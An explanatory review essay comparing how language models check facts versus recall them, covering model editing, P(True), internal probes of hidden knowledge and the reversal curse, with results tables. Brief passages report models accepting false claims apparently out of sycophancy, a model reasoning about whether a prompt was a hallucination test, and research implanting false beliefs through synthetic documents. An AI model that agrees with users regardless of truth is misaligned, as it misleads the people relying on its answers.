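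A model that learns facts from sentences can check them before it can recall them, but model editing can reverse this order, leaving a model able to produce an answer that it can't check. In model editing, researchers directly change a small set of parameters so that a model completes a sentence differently. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine editing methods on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In one example, the edit changes the completion of "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" from "French" to "English". The edited models were good at producing the new answer but did much worse when asked whether the same fact was true or false. They also tended to answer "English" when the sentence ended in "is not". Liu and colleagues suspect that the edit creates a shortcut from Darrieux's name to "English" without changing what the model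 has stored about her language.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Invented facts let researchers control exposure, but they are unlike most of what people ask about. Davidson and colleagues therefore also tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, then the flagship models of OpenAI and Google, each in three sizes. They chose records from 2002 to 2024 that get different amounts of coverage: the daily closing value of the S&P 500 index, the scores of National Basketball Association (NBA) games, and the winning numbers of the Mega Millions lottery.

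For the checks, the researchers made false claims by altering true ones. They moved the index by up to 2%, changed basketball scores by 1 to 10 points, and replaced two of the five lottery numbers. The table gives averages over the three subjects with the models set to low reasoning effort, which means they write relatively little before answering.

| Model | Recalls | Accepts true claims | Rejects false claims | Average of the two checks |
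|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% |

Every model scores higher in checking than in recall, and the difference grows as the models get smaller. For the GPT models, it rises from 28 points to 33 and then 39. The smaller models learned partly by imitating larger ones (distillation), and they rarely recalled anything that the largest model had missed.

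But part of this comes from refusals, which count as failures to recall. GPT 5.4 nano refused most open questions about the less-covered subjects, while none of the models ever refused to check a claim. Nano's 39% on checking is worse than guessing, so the 39-point difference between its two scores doesn't show that it can check claims.

Five of the six models are also better at accepting true claims than at rejecting false ones. Davidson and colleagues measure this bias towards acceptance as the difference between the two rates. It is 18 points for GPT 5.4 and 22 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but close to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers suspect the cause is sycophancy, a habit of agreeing with whatever the user proposes.

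Models don't always lean towards "yes", though. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five older models on legal texts and found that in English they leaned towards "no". Four of the five did so even when asked whether they disagreed, where "no" meant agreement. The models were given the texts and weren't checking facts from memory, but the result suggests that the direction of the bias depends on the model and the task.

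More reasoning hardly changed recall. When Davidson and colleagues raised the reasoning effort from low to medium, GPT 5.4's recall stayed at 45%. The model accepted more true claims, 90% instead of 82%, but rejected slightly fewer false ones. This shift toward accepting claims was much larger in GPT 5.4 mini, which accepted 91% of true claims instead of 71% and rejected 43% of false ones instead of 54%. The two larger Gemini models barely changed. In the smallest, the bias disappeared, mainly because the model accepted fewer true claims. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that thinking brings back many facts that models can't recall directly, but they compared thinking with no thinking, not low effort with medium.

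If a model has no memory of a fact, extra reasoning can turn into speculation about the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, judged lottery numbers from August 2002 without drawing on any knowledge of the draw. In one check, it accepted the numbers because it reasoned that statements in prompts like this usually come from real records. In another, it reasoned that such specific numbers were probably made up to test whether it would hallucinate.

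Davidson and colleagues used music charts to test whether old answers survive in these models too. The *Billboard* Hot 100 ranks songs in the United States every week, and the song at a given rank often changes from one week to the next. They asked the models whether a song had held a particular rank in a particular week. Some of the false claims used a random song from that week's top ten, and others used the song that had held the same rank in a nearby week.

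The models were worse at rejecting songs from nearby weeks than random songs. After adjusting for the year and the distance in weeks, the odds of a correct rejection were lower by about 42% for GPT 5.4 and 37% for Gemini 3 Flash. The difference was largest for songs from one week away and faded by five weeks. Davidson and colleagues read this as a trace of the multi-verse state. However, Gemini 3 Flash had about as much trouble with songs from the following weeks as with songs from the preceding ones. An old answer that survives an update would explain only the mistakes with songs from preceding weeks, while an imprecise memory of which week was which would explain both.

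### Two people disagree about a 2013 game

Davidson and colleagues give an example of what checking could add. Alice and Bob disagree about the final score of an NBA game from 2013, and Alice is right. For games from that period, GPT 5.4 recalls the score 50% of the time. When it checks a score instead, it accepts 80% of true scores and 12% of false ones.

If they ask the model for the score, there is a 50% chance that it gives the right one. They can also ask it to check each of their scores separately. There are then four possible results, whose probabilities follow by multiplication:

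| Result of the two checks | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts only Alice's score | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| Accepts only Bob's score | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| Accepts both | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| Rejects both | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

Davidson and colleagues round the first and third figures to 70% and 10%. Checking thus settles the dispute about 73% of the time, and when it does, the right person wins 97% of the time.

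The multiplication assumes that the two verdicts are independent, which probably isn't quite true. If the model can recall a game well, it will tend to get both verdicts right, and if it can recall nothing about the game, it may lean towards accepting both. But the assumption matters little for Alice. The model accepts Bob's score in only 12% of games, so it can accept both scores in at most 12%. Alice's share must lie between 68% and 80%, however the verdicts are related. Bob's could be anything from zero to 12%.

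### What recalling and comparing would achieve

The example's figure is much higher for checking (84%, the average of 80% and 88%) than for recall (50%). But a model can also check a score by recalling it and comparing the two. The following calculation uses Davidson and colleagues' figures but is not theirs.

If GPT 5.4 checked every claim this way, it would accept half of the true claims and reject nearly all of the false ones, because its own mistakes would almost never match the scores that the researchers made up. Its accuracy would average about 75%. The model's actual accuracy of 84% is 34 points above chance, but only nine points above what this method would achieve.

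A score of 84% on a balanced yes/no test becomes 68% after correcting for guesses, which is still higher than the 50% on the open questions.

The remaining advantage for 2013 is real, and it comes from games whose scores the model can't recall. If the model makes no mistakes when checking the half it can recall, then to reach its overall figures it must accept 60% of the true scores and 24% of the false ones in the other half. If it knew nothing about those games, the two percentages would be equal.

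Some of that knowledge may be rough. Changing a score by up to ten points often changes the winner, and a model that remembers only who won can reject a claim that implies the wrong winner. It may also remember the approximate score. This is still stored knowledge that the first answer didn't express, but it is much less than having the exact score stored and being unable to produce it.

The advantage is also uncertain. The researchers sampled 50 games a year, so the nine-point difference has a standard error of roughly five points. 2013 also seems to have been a favourable year. Across all years, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false basketball score in 17% of cases, so GPT 5.4 must have accepted at least 17% of false scores overall, compared with 12% in 2013.

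Averaged over all three subjects, the advantage disappears. GPT 5.4 recalls 45% of the answers, so it would score about 72.5% by recalling and comparing, and it actually scores 73%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the expected and actual scores are 82.5% and 83%. Gemini 3 Flash scores one point above what this method would achieve, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite one point below, and GPT 5.4 mini two points below. GPT 5.4 nano recalls nothing and scores 11 points below the 50% it could get by rejecting everything.

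This doesn't mean the models actually check by recalling. GPT 5.4 accepts 82% of true claims, nearly twice as many as it could by comparing them with its own answers. But it also accepts 36% of false claims, when it would accept almost none by comparing, and the two effects cancel out. A stricter threshold for acceptance might keep some of the benefit. The large raw gaps in the table are about what we would expect from testing the same knowledge with yes/no questions.

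Chandak and colleagues also found little difference between checking and answering on the MMLU-Pro exam when models had to judge each option separately. Smaller models were worse at checking, as GPT 5.4 nano is here.

The calculation is a weaker objection to the experiments with invented facts. After the unrelated training, the models still accepted right answers they could no longer recall, whereas a model that checks by recalling would have rejected them. But the models may have accepted "Hoibalbali" only because the name was familiar, without knowing which disease it cures.

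### Why the trivia filter found nothing

Davidson and colleagues use the third regime to explain the result on Natural Questions. In their view, people ask about well-covered facts, and the models' recall of these facts had caught up with checking by the time Song and colleagues tested them.

This fits poorly with how little the models recalled. The best of the four Qwen-2 models answered only about 41% of the questions correctly. If most of the facts had reached the third regime, the models should have recalled most of them. The explanation could still work if nearly every fact was either very well learned or hardly learned at all, but trivia ranges from capital cities to minor television characters, so many facts should lie in between.

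A rival explanation is that the two studies used different wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues made theirs by randomly changing scores and prices, whereas the filter had to reject the model's own mistakes.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) isolate this effect better than the trivia studies do. They had six models answer questions about medical images, then asked every model to judge all the wrong answers without revealing which model had written each one. Some models accept more answers than others, and some write mistakes that are easier to accept, so the researchers adjusted for both. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were still between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own.

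Jin and colleagues also had the models solve the questions again without seeing their first answers. When the first answer was wrong, the second was the same or compatible with it 79% of the time. Recalling a fact again and comparing the two answers would therefore do little to catch such mistakes. The answers depended on reading an image as well as on stored facts, but the problem doesn't seem specific to images.

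Two other results support this. When the models studied by Song and colleagues rated their own solutions from 1 to 10, every model gave a 10 more often than any other score. *Variation in Verification* (2025) pairs 15 checking models with 15 answering models and reports that checkers miss more errors when the answering model is more capable, because its solutions contain fewer obvious mistakes.

The two explanations could both be true, but an experiment could separate them. Researchers could take invented facts in the second regime, let the models write their own answers, and filter those answers. The filter should help if the trivia result came from well-learned facts, and fail again if the result came from the models' own mistakes being hard to reject.

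### Short sentences, late training and single steps

Davidson and colleagues taught each fact through ten short sentences that state it outright. They expect the gap to be larger with ordinary text, which is messier and mentions a fact less often. More varied text can also change what a model accepts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by training it on 40,000 synthetic documents per fact, such as news articles and textbook passages. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Afterwards, the model usually missed the errors when asked to find them in a text that contained the false fact. Training on paraphrases alone carried over less well to related tasks. Thorough enough training can therefore replace the old answer with the new one, and the multi-verse state may result from updating a fact with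 only a few similar sentences.

Even so, models trained on very implausible facts showed a similar split between using a claim and recognising it as false. A model trained on the false claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square, applied the cube law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

Davidson and colleagues also added the invented facts after the models' main training, and facts added that late may behave differently. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), models learned facts about new people slowly during later training and quickly lost what they had known about others. The rapid loss of recall that Davidson and colleagues observed may therefore be partly typical of late training. They reply that companies increasingly add knowledge between the main training and the assistant training, and that the flagship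 models show similar patterns for facts learned in the ordinary way. But the flagship results are weak support for a gap between checking and recall, since their averages match what a model would achieve by recalling each fact and comparing it with the claim.

Every fact in the study takes a single step to recall. Davidson and colleagues left out questions that require combining two facts, such as who was president when a certain song topped the charts, because a wrong answer could come from faulty reasoning as well as faulty memory.

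## Answers a model never produces but ranks first

The models that Davidson and colleagues trained could accept an answer they failed to recall, but only because the researchers had supplied it. A model that filters its own answers has to produce the right one before it can accept it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this requirement excludes a right answer that the model could otherwise accept. The researchers drew 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models, added the right answer where it was missing, and compared several ways of ranking the list. On 9% of the questions, a probe trained on a model's internal activations ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although it was not among the 1,000 answers the model had produced.

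### Who makes the Volvo B58?

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank answers. They pair every correct answer to a question with every incorrect one and define K as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. A random order gives a K of 50% on average, and 100% means that every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one.

K depends on where the scores come from. The *answer probability* is the chance that the model would write exactly a given answer, found by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's successive pieces. A variant takes the geometric mean of those probabilities, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. P(True) comes from asking the model whether a given answer is correct. The probe is a linear classifier that takes as input the model's activations while it processes the question and answer, rather than the model's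 output.

The researchers illustrate this with Gemma 2 9B and the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The list contains two correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| Candidate | Correct? | Answer probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
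|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

By answer probability, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", while "Volvo Buses" comes last, so K is 3/8. Adjusting for length moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which lowers K to 2/8. By P(True), "Volvo" ranks above two wrong answers. "Volvo Buses" ranks above three and ties with "BMW Group", which doesn't count as a win. Only the probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

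The probe's scores would still be a poor test of whether an answer is correct, since a cutoff of 0.5 would reject all six answers, including the two correct ones. Its ranking may also reflect something simpler than knowledge of buses. Both correct answers contain the word "Volvo", which is in the question, so a classifier that favoured answers repeating a word from the question would do just as well here.

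### The origin of P(True)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They showed a model a question, such as who the first US president was, along with a proposed answer and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", then measured the probability the model assigned to "(A)". When the proposed answers came from existing multiple-choice tests, their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers it rated at 70% were right.

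The model's own answers were harder to judge than answers from elsewhere. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that this may be because they lie close to the model's own boundary between true and false. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually near 50%. Answers written by smaller models were also easier for models of every size to judge. These are early signs of the selection effect that later appeared in the trivia filtering tests.

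Even so, across trivia, text completion, arithmetic, school maths and programming, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues thought this fitted the intuition that verifying an answer is often easier than generating one.

But this comparison pools answers to different questions, so a model can do well by rejecting whatever it says about unfamiliar subjects. Another experiment in the same paper shows how well this can work. The researchers trained a model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. When a trivia question the model usually got right was paired with one it usually got wrong, the model predicted a higher chance of success on the first in 86% of pairs.

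K excludes this kind of success because it compares only answers to the same question. A score that reflected only the question's difficulty would be the same for every answer, so it would never rank a correct answer above a wrong one.

### Spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels

Gekhman and colleagues put about 1,700 questions to the assistant versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions were of four types: who somebody is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, and which record label represents an artist. They chose these types because the answers are hard to guess and have only one level of detail, unlike answers to "Where is it located?"

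For each question, the researchers first collected the model's *greedy* answer, which it writes by choosing the most probable next piece of text at every step. They then sampled 1,000 more answers according to the model's probabilities. A different model, Qwen2.5-14B, judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer from Wikidata. The researchers checked a sample of its judgements by hand and estimated its accuracy at over 99%. High accuracy was easy to reach because incorrect answers outnumbered correct ones by about 60 to 1, but 91–100% of the answers it marked as correct were correct.

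The reference answer was missing from the samples for 64% of the questions, and the researchers added it. All the wrong candidates were the model's own mistakes, which are harder to reject than altered basketball scores.

The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding. For each question, they used that right answer and a wrong one sampled from the same model. If the wrong answers had come from questions the model couldn't answer, the probe might have learned to detect unfamiliar subjects instead of incorrect answers. The researchers also removed training questions that overlapped with the test, so the probe could not learn the test answers.

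### P(True) against answer probability

P(True) gave a higher K than either version of the answer probability for all three models and all four types of question. The answer probability determines what a model writes when it recalls an answer, and P(True) is its judgement when it checks a proposed one. Checking ranked the same candidates better, so it must have used something that recall did not.

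Some of the advantage may come from wording rather than knowledge. Answer probability applies to one exact string, so a correct answer can score close to zero if the model would normally phrase it differently. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which split the probability between them. In the Volvo example, the reference answer is "Volvo Buses", but the model only ever wrote "Volvo". P(True) avoids this problem because the model judges the wording it is given instead of having to produce it.

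The result also need not contradict the tests on Natural Questions, where filtering by the model's own verdicts gained almost nothing. K counts each distinct answer once, however often the model gives it. Suppose a model's 1,000 samples contain the right answer 200 times, one popular mistake 700 times, and 100 other mistakes once each. A score that ranks the right answer above all the rare mistakes but below the popular one orders 100 of the 101 right-wrong pairs correctly, so K is about 99% even though the top-ranked answer is still the popular mistake.

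P(True) could therefore raise K by ranking rare mistakes below correct answers, without making the chosen answer right more often. Gekhman and colleagues measured the accuracy of chosen answers for the probe and the answer probability, but not for P(True). Their evidence that checking beats recalling is consistent across models and question types, but it only concerns how well answers are ranked.

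### The probe against P(True)

The probe had a higher K than P(True) in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its average relative advantage was 40%, the equivalent of K rising from 50% to 70%. The advantage was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. It was small for Llama largely because P(True) worked well for that model, since the probe beat Llama's answer probabilities by much more.

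The probe's advantage over P(True) suggests that the activations contain information that the model expresses neither when it answers nor when it checks, so this result isn't a comparison of checking with recalling. Gekhman and colleagues call this information *hidden knowledge*. Rewording the yes/no question may not bring it out, and training a probe requires access to the activations and a set of questions with known answers.

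They define knowledge as hidden only if an internal score beats every possible score based on the output, but they compared the probe with just three such scores. The probe was also trained on 2,000 questions with labelled answers, while P(True) came from a fixed prompt with no examples. A stronger check might have narrowed the gap. Kadavath and colleagues, for instance, improved P(True) on short answers by first showing the model five of its own answers as "brainstormed ideas".

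*Revealing economic facts* (2025) supports the idea of unexpressed information with a different task, estimating economic statistics. It reports that linear models trained on a language model's hidden states, the activations at a given layer, often gave better estimates than the language model's written answers, especially for less common statistics. A few dozen labelled examples were enough to train the linear models, and the result held for language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one trained to reason. However, a linear model might estimate a region's unemployment from other things the language model has stored about the region, so a better estimate doesn't prove that the exact figure was stored.

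### A thousand wrong answers

All 1,000 samples were wrong on 56% of the questions. The probe still ranked the added right answer first on 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those where every sample was wrong. The figure is 7.2% under a stricter definition, which requires that no correct answer appeared in any wording, that the reference answer had a probability below 1%, and that K was 100%.

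Luck can't explain many of these cases. On questions about spouses, the models gave more than 200 distinct answers per question on average, so a random order would very rarely put the right one first. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which people can't produce a word they would recognise at once.

Failing to appear in 1,000 samples doesn't mean that an answer is impossible. If the model gives it a probability p, the chance that it never appears is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰:

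| Probability of the answer | Chance that 1,000 samples all miss it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

More sampling would find some of the missing answers, but an answer with a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes 100,000 attempts on average. In the experiment, the last 200 of Mistral's 1,000 samples on questions about authors added only 0.3 percentage points to the total probability of the answers found so far.

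The probe may also have ranked the added answer first for reasons unrelated to its truth. That answer came from Wikidata, while the other candidates came from the model. The right answers used to train the probe all matched Wikidata's wording exactly, and the wrong ones came from sampling at a setting that favours unusual outputs. The probe could therefore have learned to give higher scores to names written the way they appear in a database. It can't simply have learned to favour answers the model is likely to produce, because these answers were extremely unlikely. To test for the effect of wording, researchers could add the names of other people from Wikidata and check whether the probe also ranks those first.

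### What a checker can do with the list

Gekhman and colleagues also measured how often each method's top choice was right. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| How the answer is chosen | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Random sample | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Most frequent sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest answer probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
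| Probe | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Probe, with the right answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect checker, samples only | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

Sampling 1,000 answers and using the probe to choose one raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. More than a third of that gain came from finding the most probable answer, which greedy decoding can miss because it picks one token at a time. The probe itself added 1.4 percentage points.

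For Gemma, that contribution was only half a point, even though Gemma had the largest gap in K. So a large amount of hidden knowledge, as measured by K, doesn't guarantee many more right answers.

Adding the right answer to the list raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%. The probe couldn't have gained the extra 8.3 points before, because it can't choose an answer that isn't on the list. Without the addition, even a perfect checker would have reached at most 44.3%, because the list contained only wrong answers to the remaining questions.

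The perfect checker scored 44.3% because a right answer was among the samples for that share of the questions. The probe chose a right answer for 23.7%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of the right answers it missed were lucky guesses. In 1,000 attempts to name somebody's wife, a model may produce the right name without having stored anything about the marriage, and then it has no basis for preferring that name.

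A checker is more useful when the candidate answers come from outside the model. Two people who disagree about who wrote a book bring their own candidates, and a catalogue of record labels could supply every plausible answer to a question about a musician's label. Otherwise, something has to change what the model proposes. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking before answering can do this for some facts, whereas Gekhman and colleagues asked only for short answers with no reasoning.

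### Fact, uncertainty or typical mistake

Other researchers had trained probes to predict whether an answer is correct, often with high accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues accept that such probes may detect uncertainty instead of the fact, since knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't require knowing the right one. They reply that ranking all the answers to one question is much more likely to reflect knowledge of the fact. Comparing answers to the same question deals with uncertainty about the question as a whole, but a probe might still rely on features of the answers, such as how they are written or how typical they are of mistakes.

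*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) shows how much a probe can learn from the question alone. Kazei trained probes on the hidden state just before a model starts its answer, and compared them with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, length and subject. If a model fails on most questions about recent events, for example, a classifier can predict many failures just from the mention of 2025. On Kazei's own set of 784 questions, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B beat the best of these classifiers by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise.

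Llama 3.2 3B was very different. On two other sets, PopQA and TriviaQA, its probe beat the question-only classifiers by 21 to 25 points. These margins were 5.7 and 2.2 times as large as Qwen's, and about 81% of Llama's advantage remained when Kazei trained the probe on one set and tested it on another. Size doesn't seem to be the reason, because a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters did about as well as the smaller Qwen model. Kazei points out that Llama 3's training included a stage that taught it to refuse questions it had been answering confidently but incorrectly. Whatever the cause, a result from one family of models may not hold for another.

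Outperforming the question text is a weak test of the hidden states, however, if the model's output already contains the same information. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) used a stricter test in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. They trained a classifier on everything available without the hidden states: the question, the answer, the probabilities of its pieces, the agreement between repeated answers and, on one task, the model's stated confidence. They then measured how much adding the hidden states improved the classifier.

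The gain was tiny on an open recall task, in which models had to produce the identifiers of known software weaknesses and attack techniques. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of pairs in which an error got a higher error score than a correct response rose from 97.1% to 97.5%. The hidden states alone reached 91.5%, which would look like strong evidence of internal knowledge if the output hadn't been tested first. The gain was larger on multiple-choice questions, where the same model's figure rose from 76.9% to 80.8%.

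In the open recall result, a classifier at 97% has little room to improve. The task also counted a response as an error only if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist, so a real identifier for the wrong weakness passed. That is closer to spotting invented identifiers than to knowing which answer is right. Li, Ma and Wang criticise earlier studies for comparing hidden states with simple output signals. They don't discuss the *Inside-Out* experiment, but the criticism seems to apply to it, because Gekhman and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations but not on the combined output signals.

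A weak comparison can also make hidden states look more informative than they are. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers to 50 questions, then ranked new answers by how far their hidden states pointed in the direction of that average. This ranking beat one based on length-adjusted answer probability by up to 32 percentage points on science exam questions and by 38 to 52 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

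But answer probability is a weak way to test a model on multiple choice, because a model that isn't shown the options spreads its probability over different wordings. Armstrong and colleagues scored each option separately by its probability, so the comparison may understate what the models could express if they were shown a lettered list. The large gain on TruthfulQA may also have little to do with hidden knowledge, since Chandak and colleagues had shown that a small model can often pick the benchmark's right answers without being shown the questions.

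The method did not improve recall. When the researchers used the direction to choose among five answers a model had written to each TriviaQA question, accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for the greedy answer. Choosing a correct answer whenever the five included one would have given 46.7%. They attributed this to a difference in format, because they had computed the direction from short exam answers and the model wrote longer ones.

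Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) investigated a more basic problem with typical mistakes in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. Asked to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model may write "Chicago" because the two names often appear together. In their example, the same association produces a correct answer when the question is where he studied. If hidden states reflect the strength of the association and not whether the answer is true, a probe will have trouble telling the two answers apart.

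To test this, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They counted a mistake as driven by an association if blocking changed the predictions more than it did on average for correct answers. They classified 1,406 of Llama-3-8B's 8,787 mistakes this way. Detection methods ranked correct answers above the other mistakes 86–93% of the time, but above the association-driven ones only 48–69% of the time, where chance is 50%.

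These comparisons are between answers to different questions, so they don't directly contradict the rankings in the *Inside-Out* experiment. In the Volvo example, the probe ranked "BMW" fifth out of six, which suggests that a probe can sometimes overcome a strong association. But users are likely to meet associated mistakes when they ask about famous people. When Cheang and colleagues sorted the subjects by Wikipedia page views, associated mistakes made up about 1% of all mistakes about the least viewed subjects and 29% of those about the most viewed.

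## Tom Cruise's mother: asking in the reverse direction

Gekhman and colleagues had to train a probe on a model's activations to find answers that the model never wrote. For some facts, reversing the question is enough. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 who Tom Cruise's mother is, and it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When they asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, it failed to name Tom Cruise. Both questions are about the same fact, so a check that reverses the original question may draw on knowledge that the first attempt missed, but it may also miss knowledge that the first attempt had.

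### Celebrities' parents and an imaginary composer

Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It was right 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked for the child of each parent, and GPT-4 succeeded in 33% of cases, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. Since the second test used only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction, the 33% should be compared with 100%, not 79%.

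Training to protect people's privacy may have made GPT-4 less likely to answer. But the Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

The researchers couldn't see what text these models had learned from, so they also taught GPT-3 facts about invented people. Some sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Others put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne". Each group had 30 facts in 30 wordings each. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, then answered new questions about them:

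| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The figure is 50% partly because the scoring required an exact match, and a long description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

A model might fail to write the right name and still assign it a higher probability than other names. Berglund and colleagues tested this for the facts that put the name before the description. They gave the model a description and compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the same data. In 12 training runs with models of four sizes, they found no statistically significant difference, and in 11 of the runs the random name was slightly more probable on average. Using more data did not help, and neither did including other facts in both orders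 so that the model could learn that facts are reversible.

If the prompt contained the fact in one order, GPT-4 could easily infer the other. The failure, which the researchers named the *reversal curse*, affects facts that a model has to retrieve from its parameters.

### Why next-word training works in one direction

When a language model trains on the sentence about Daphne Barrington, it predicts each piece from the pieces before it. The director's name comes before the film's title, so training makes the title more probable after the name. The title hasn't appeared yet when the model predicts the name, so no training step on this sentence teaches it to predict the name from the title.

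Training on "A is B" raises P(B | A), the probability of B given A, but does not change P(A | B). Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, tested this explanation with GLM, a model that can learn either by predicting the next word or by filling in blanks. A blank can cover the name while the rest of the sentence stays visible. They trained GLM on sentences about the invented celebrities that always put the name first, then asked for the name. After next-word training, accuracy was 0% for both the 2-billion- and 10-billion-parameter versions. After training with blanks, it was 88% and 74%. The sentences were the same, so the difference came from what the model had to predict.

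In Jiang and colleagues' test, the two models that chose well among their own trivia answers had also learned by filling in missing text. This may not be a coincidence, though the test did not involve reverse questions.

Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A so that it includes information about B. It would make sense to change the representation of B as well, but training only adjusts what improves the current prediction, which starts from A. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* analyses this mathematically for very simple models. According to Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, the analysis proves that training on "A is B" strengthens a weight that leads from A to B but not the separate weight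 from B to A. The probability of the forward answer approaches one, while the probability of the reverse answer never rises above that of a random guess.

Real training text contains many facts in both orders, which hides the problem for well-known ones. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that even trillions of words don't remove it because of Zipf's law, by which a few things come up constantly and most come up rarely. An obscure fact may appear only a handful of times, always in the same order. Many pages about Tom Cruise mention his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but few pages are about her.

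### True claims that fail the check

Suppose a model has written that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, and a user checks this by asking it who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. If the model names somebody else or gives no name, the user may wrongly conclude that the claim was false. The results for GPT-4 suggest how common such false alarms could be.

Out of 100 answers about celebrities' parents, 79 would be right. If the other 21 are wrong names, and asking the reverse question never confirms a wrong name, this check would confirm about 26 of the right answers and reject the other 53, along with all 21 wrong ones. Of the 74 rejected answers, 72% would be right.

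Passing the check is still informative. If a false claim passes 1% of the time and a true one 33%, a true claim is 33 times as likely to pass as a false one. A failure is only weak evidence against a claim, because a false claim is only about one and a half times as likely to fail as a true one (99% against 67%). A user who treats both results as equally meaningful will throw away many correct answers.

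Calderon and colleagues found a much smaller gap between direct and reverse questions in the newer GPT-5. But better recall doesn't remove all false alarms, because a reverse question can have several correct answers. If a model asked to name a child of Tom Cruise's mother names one of his sisters, it has not contradicted the claim that she is his mother. Asking who was born in a given city would be even less useful. The same risks apply to any check that starts from the answer, including methods in which a model reconstructs the question from it.

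The asymmetry can also help with verification. If a model has guessed that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise, the user can check the guess by asking who Tom Cruise's mother is, a question the model is better at answering. This works only if the right name is available as a candidate.

### Four names to choose from

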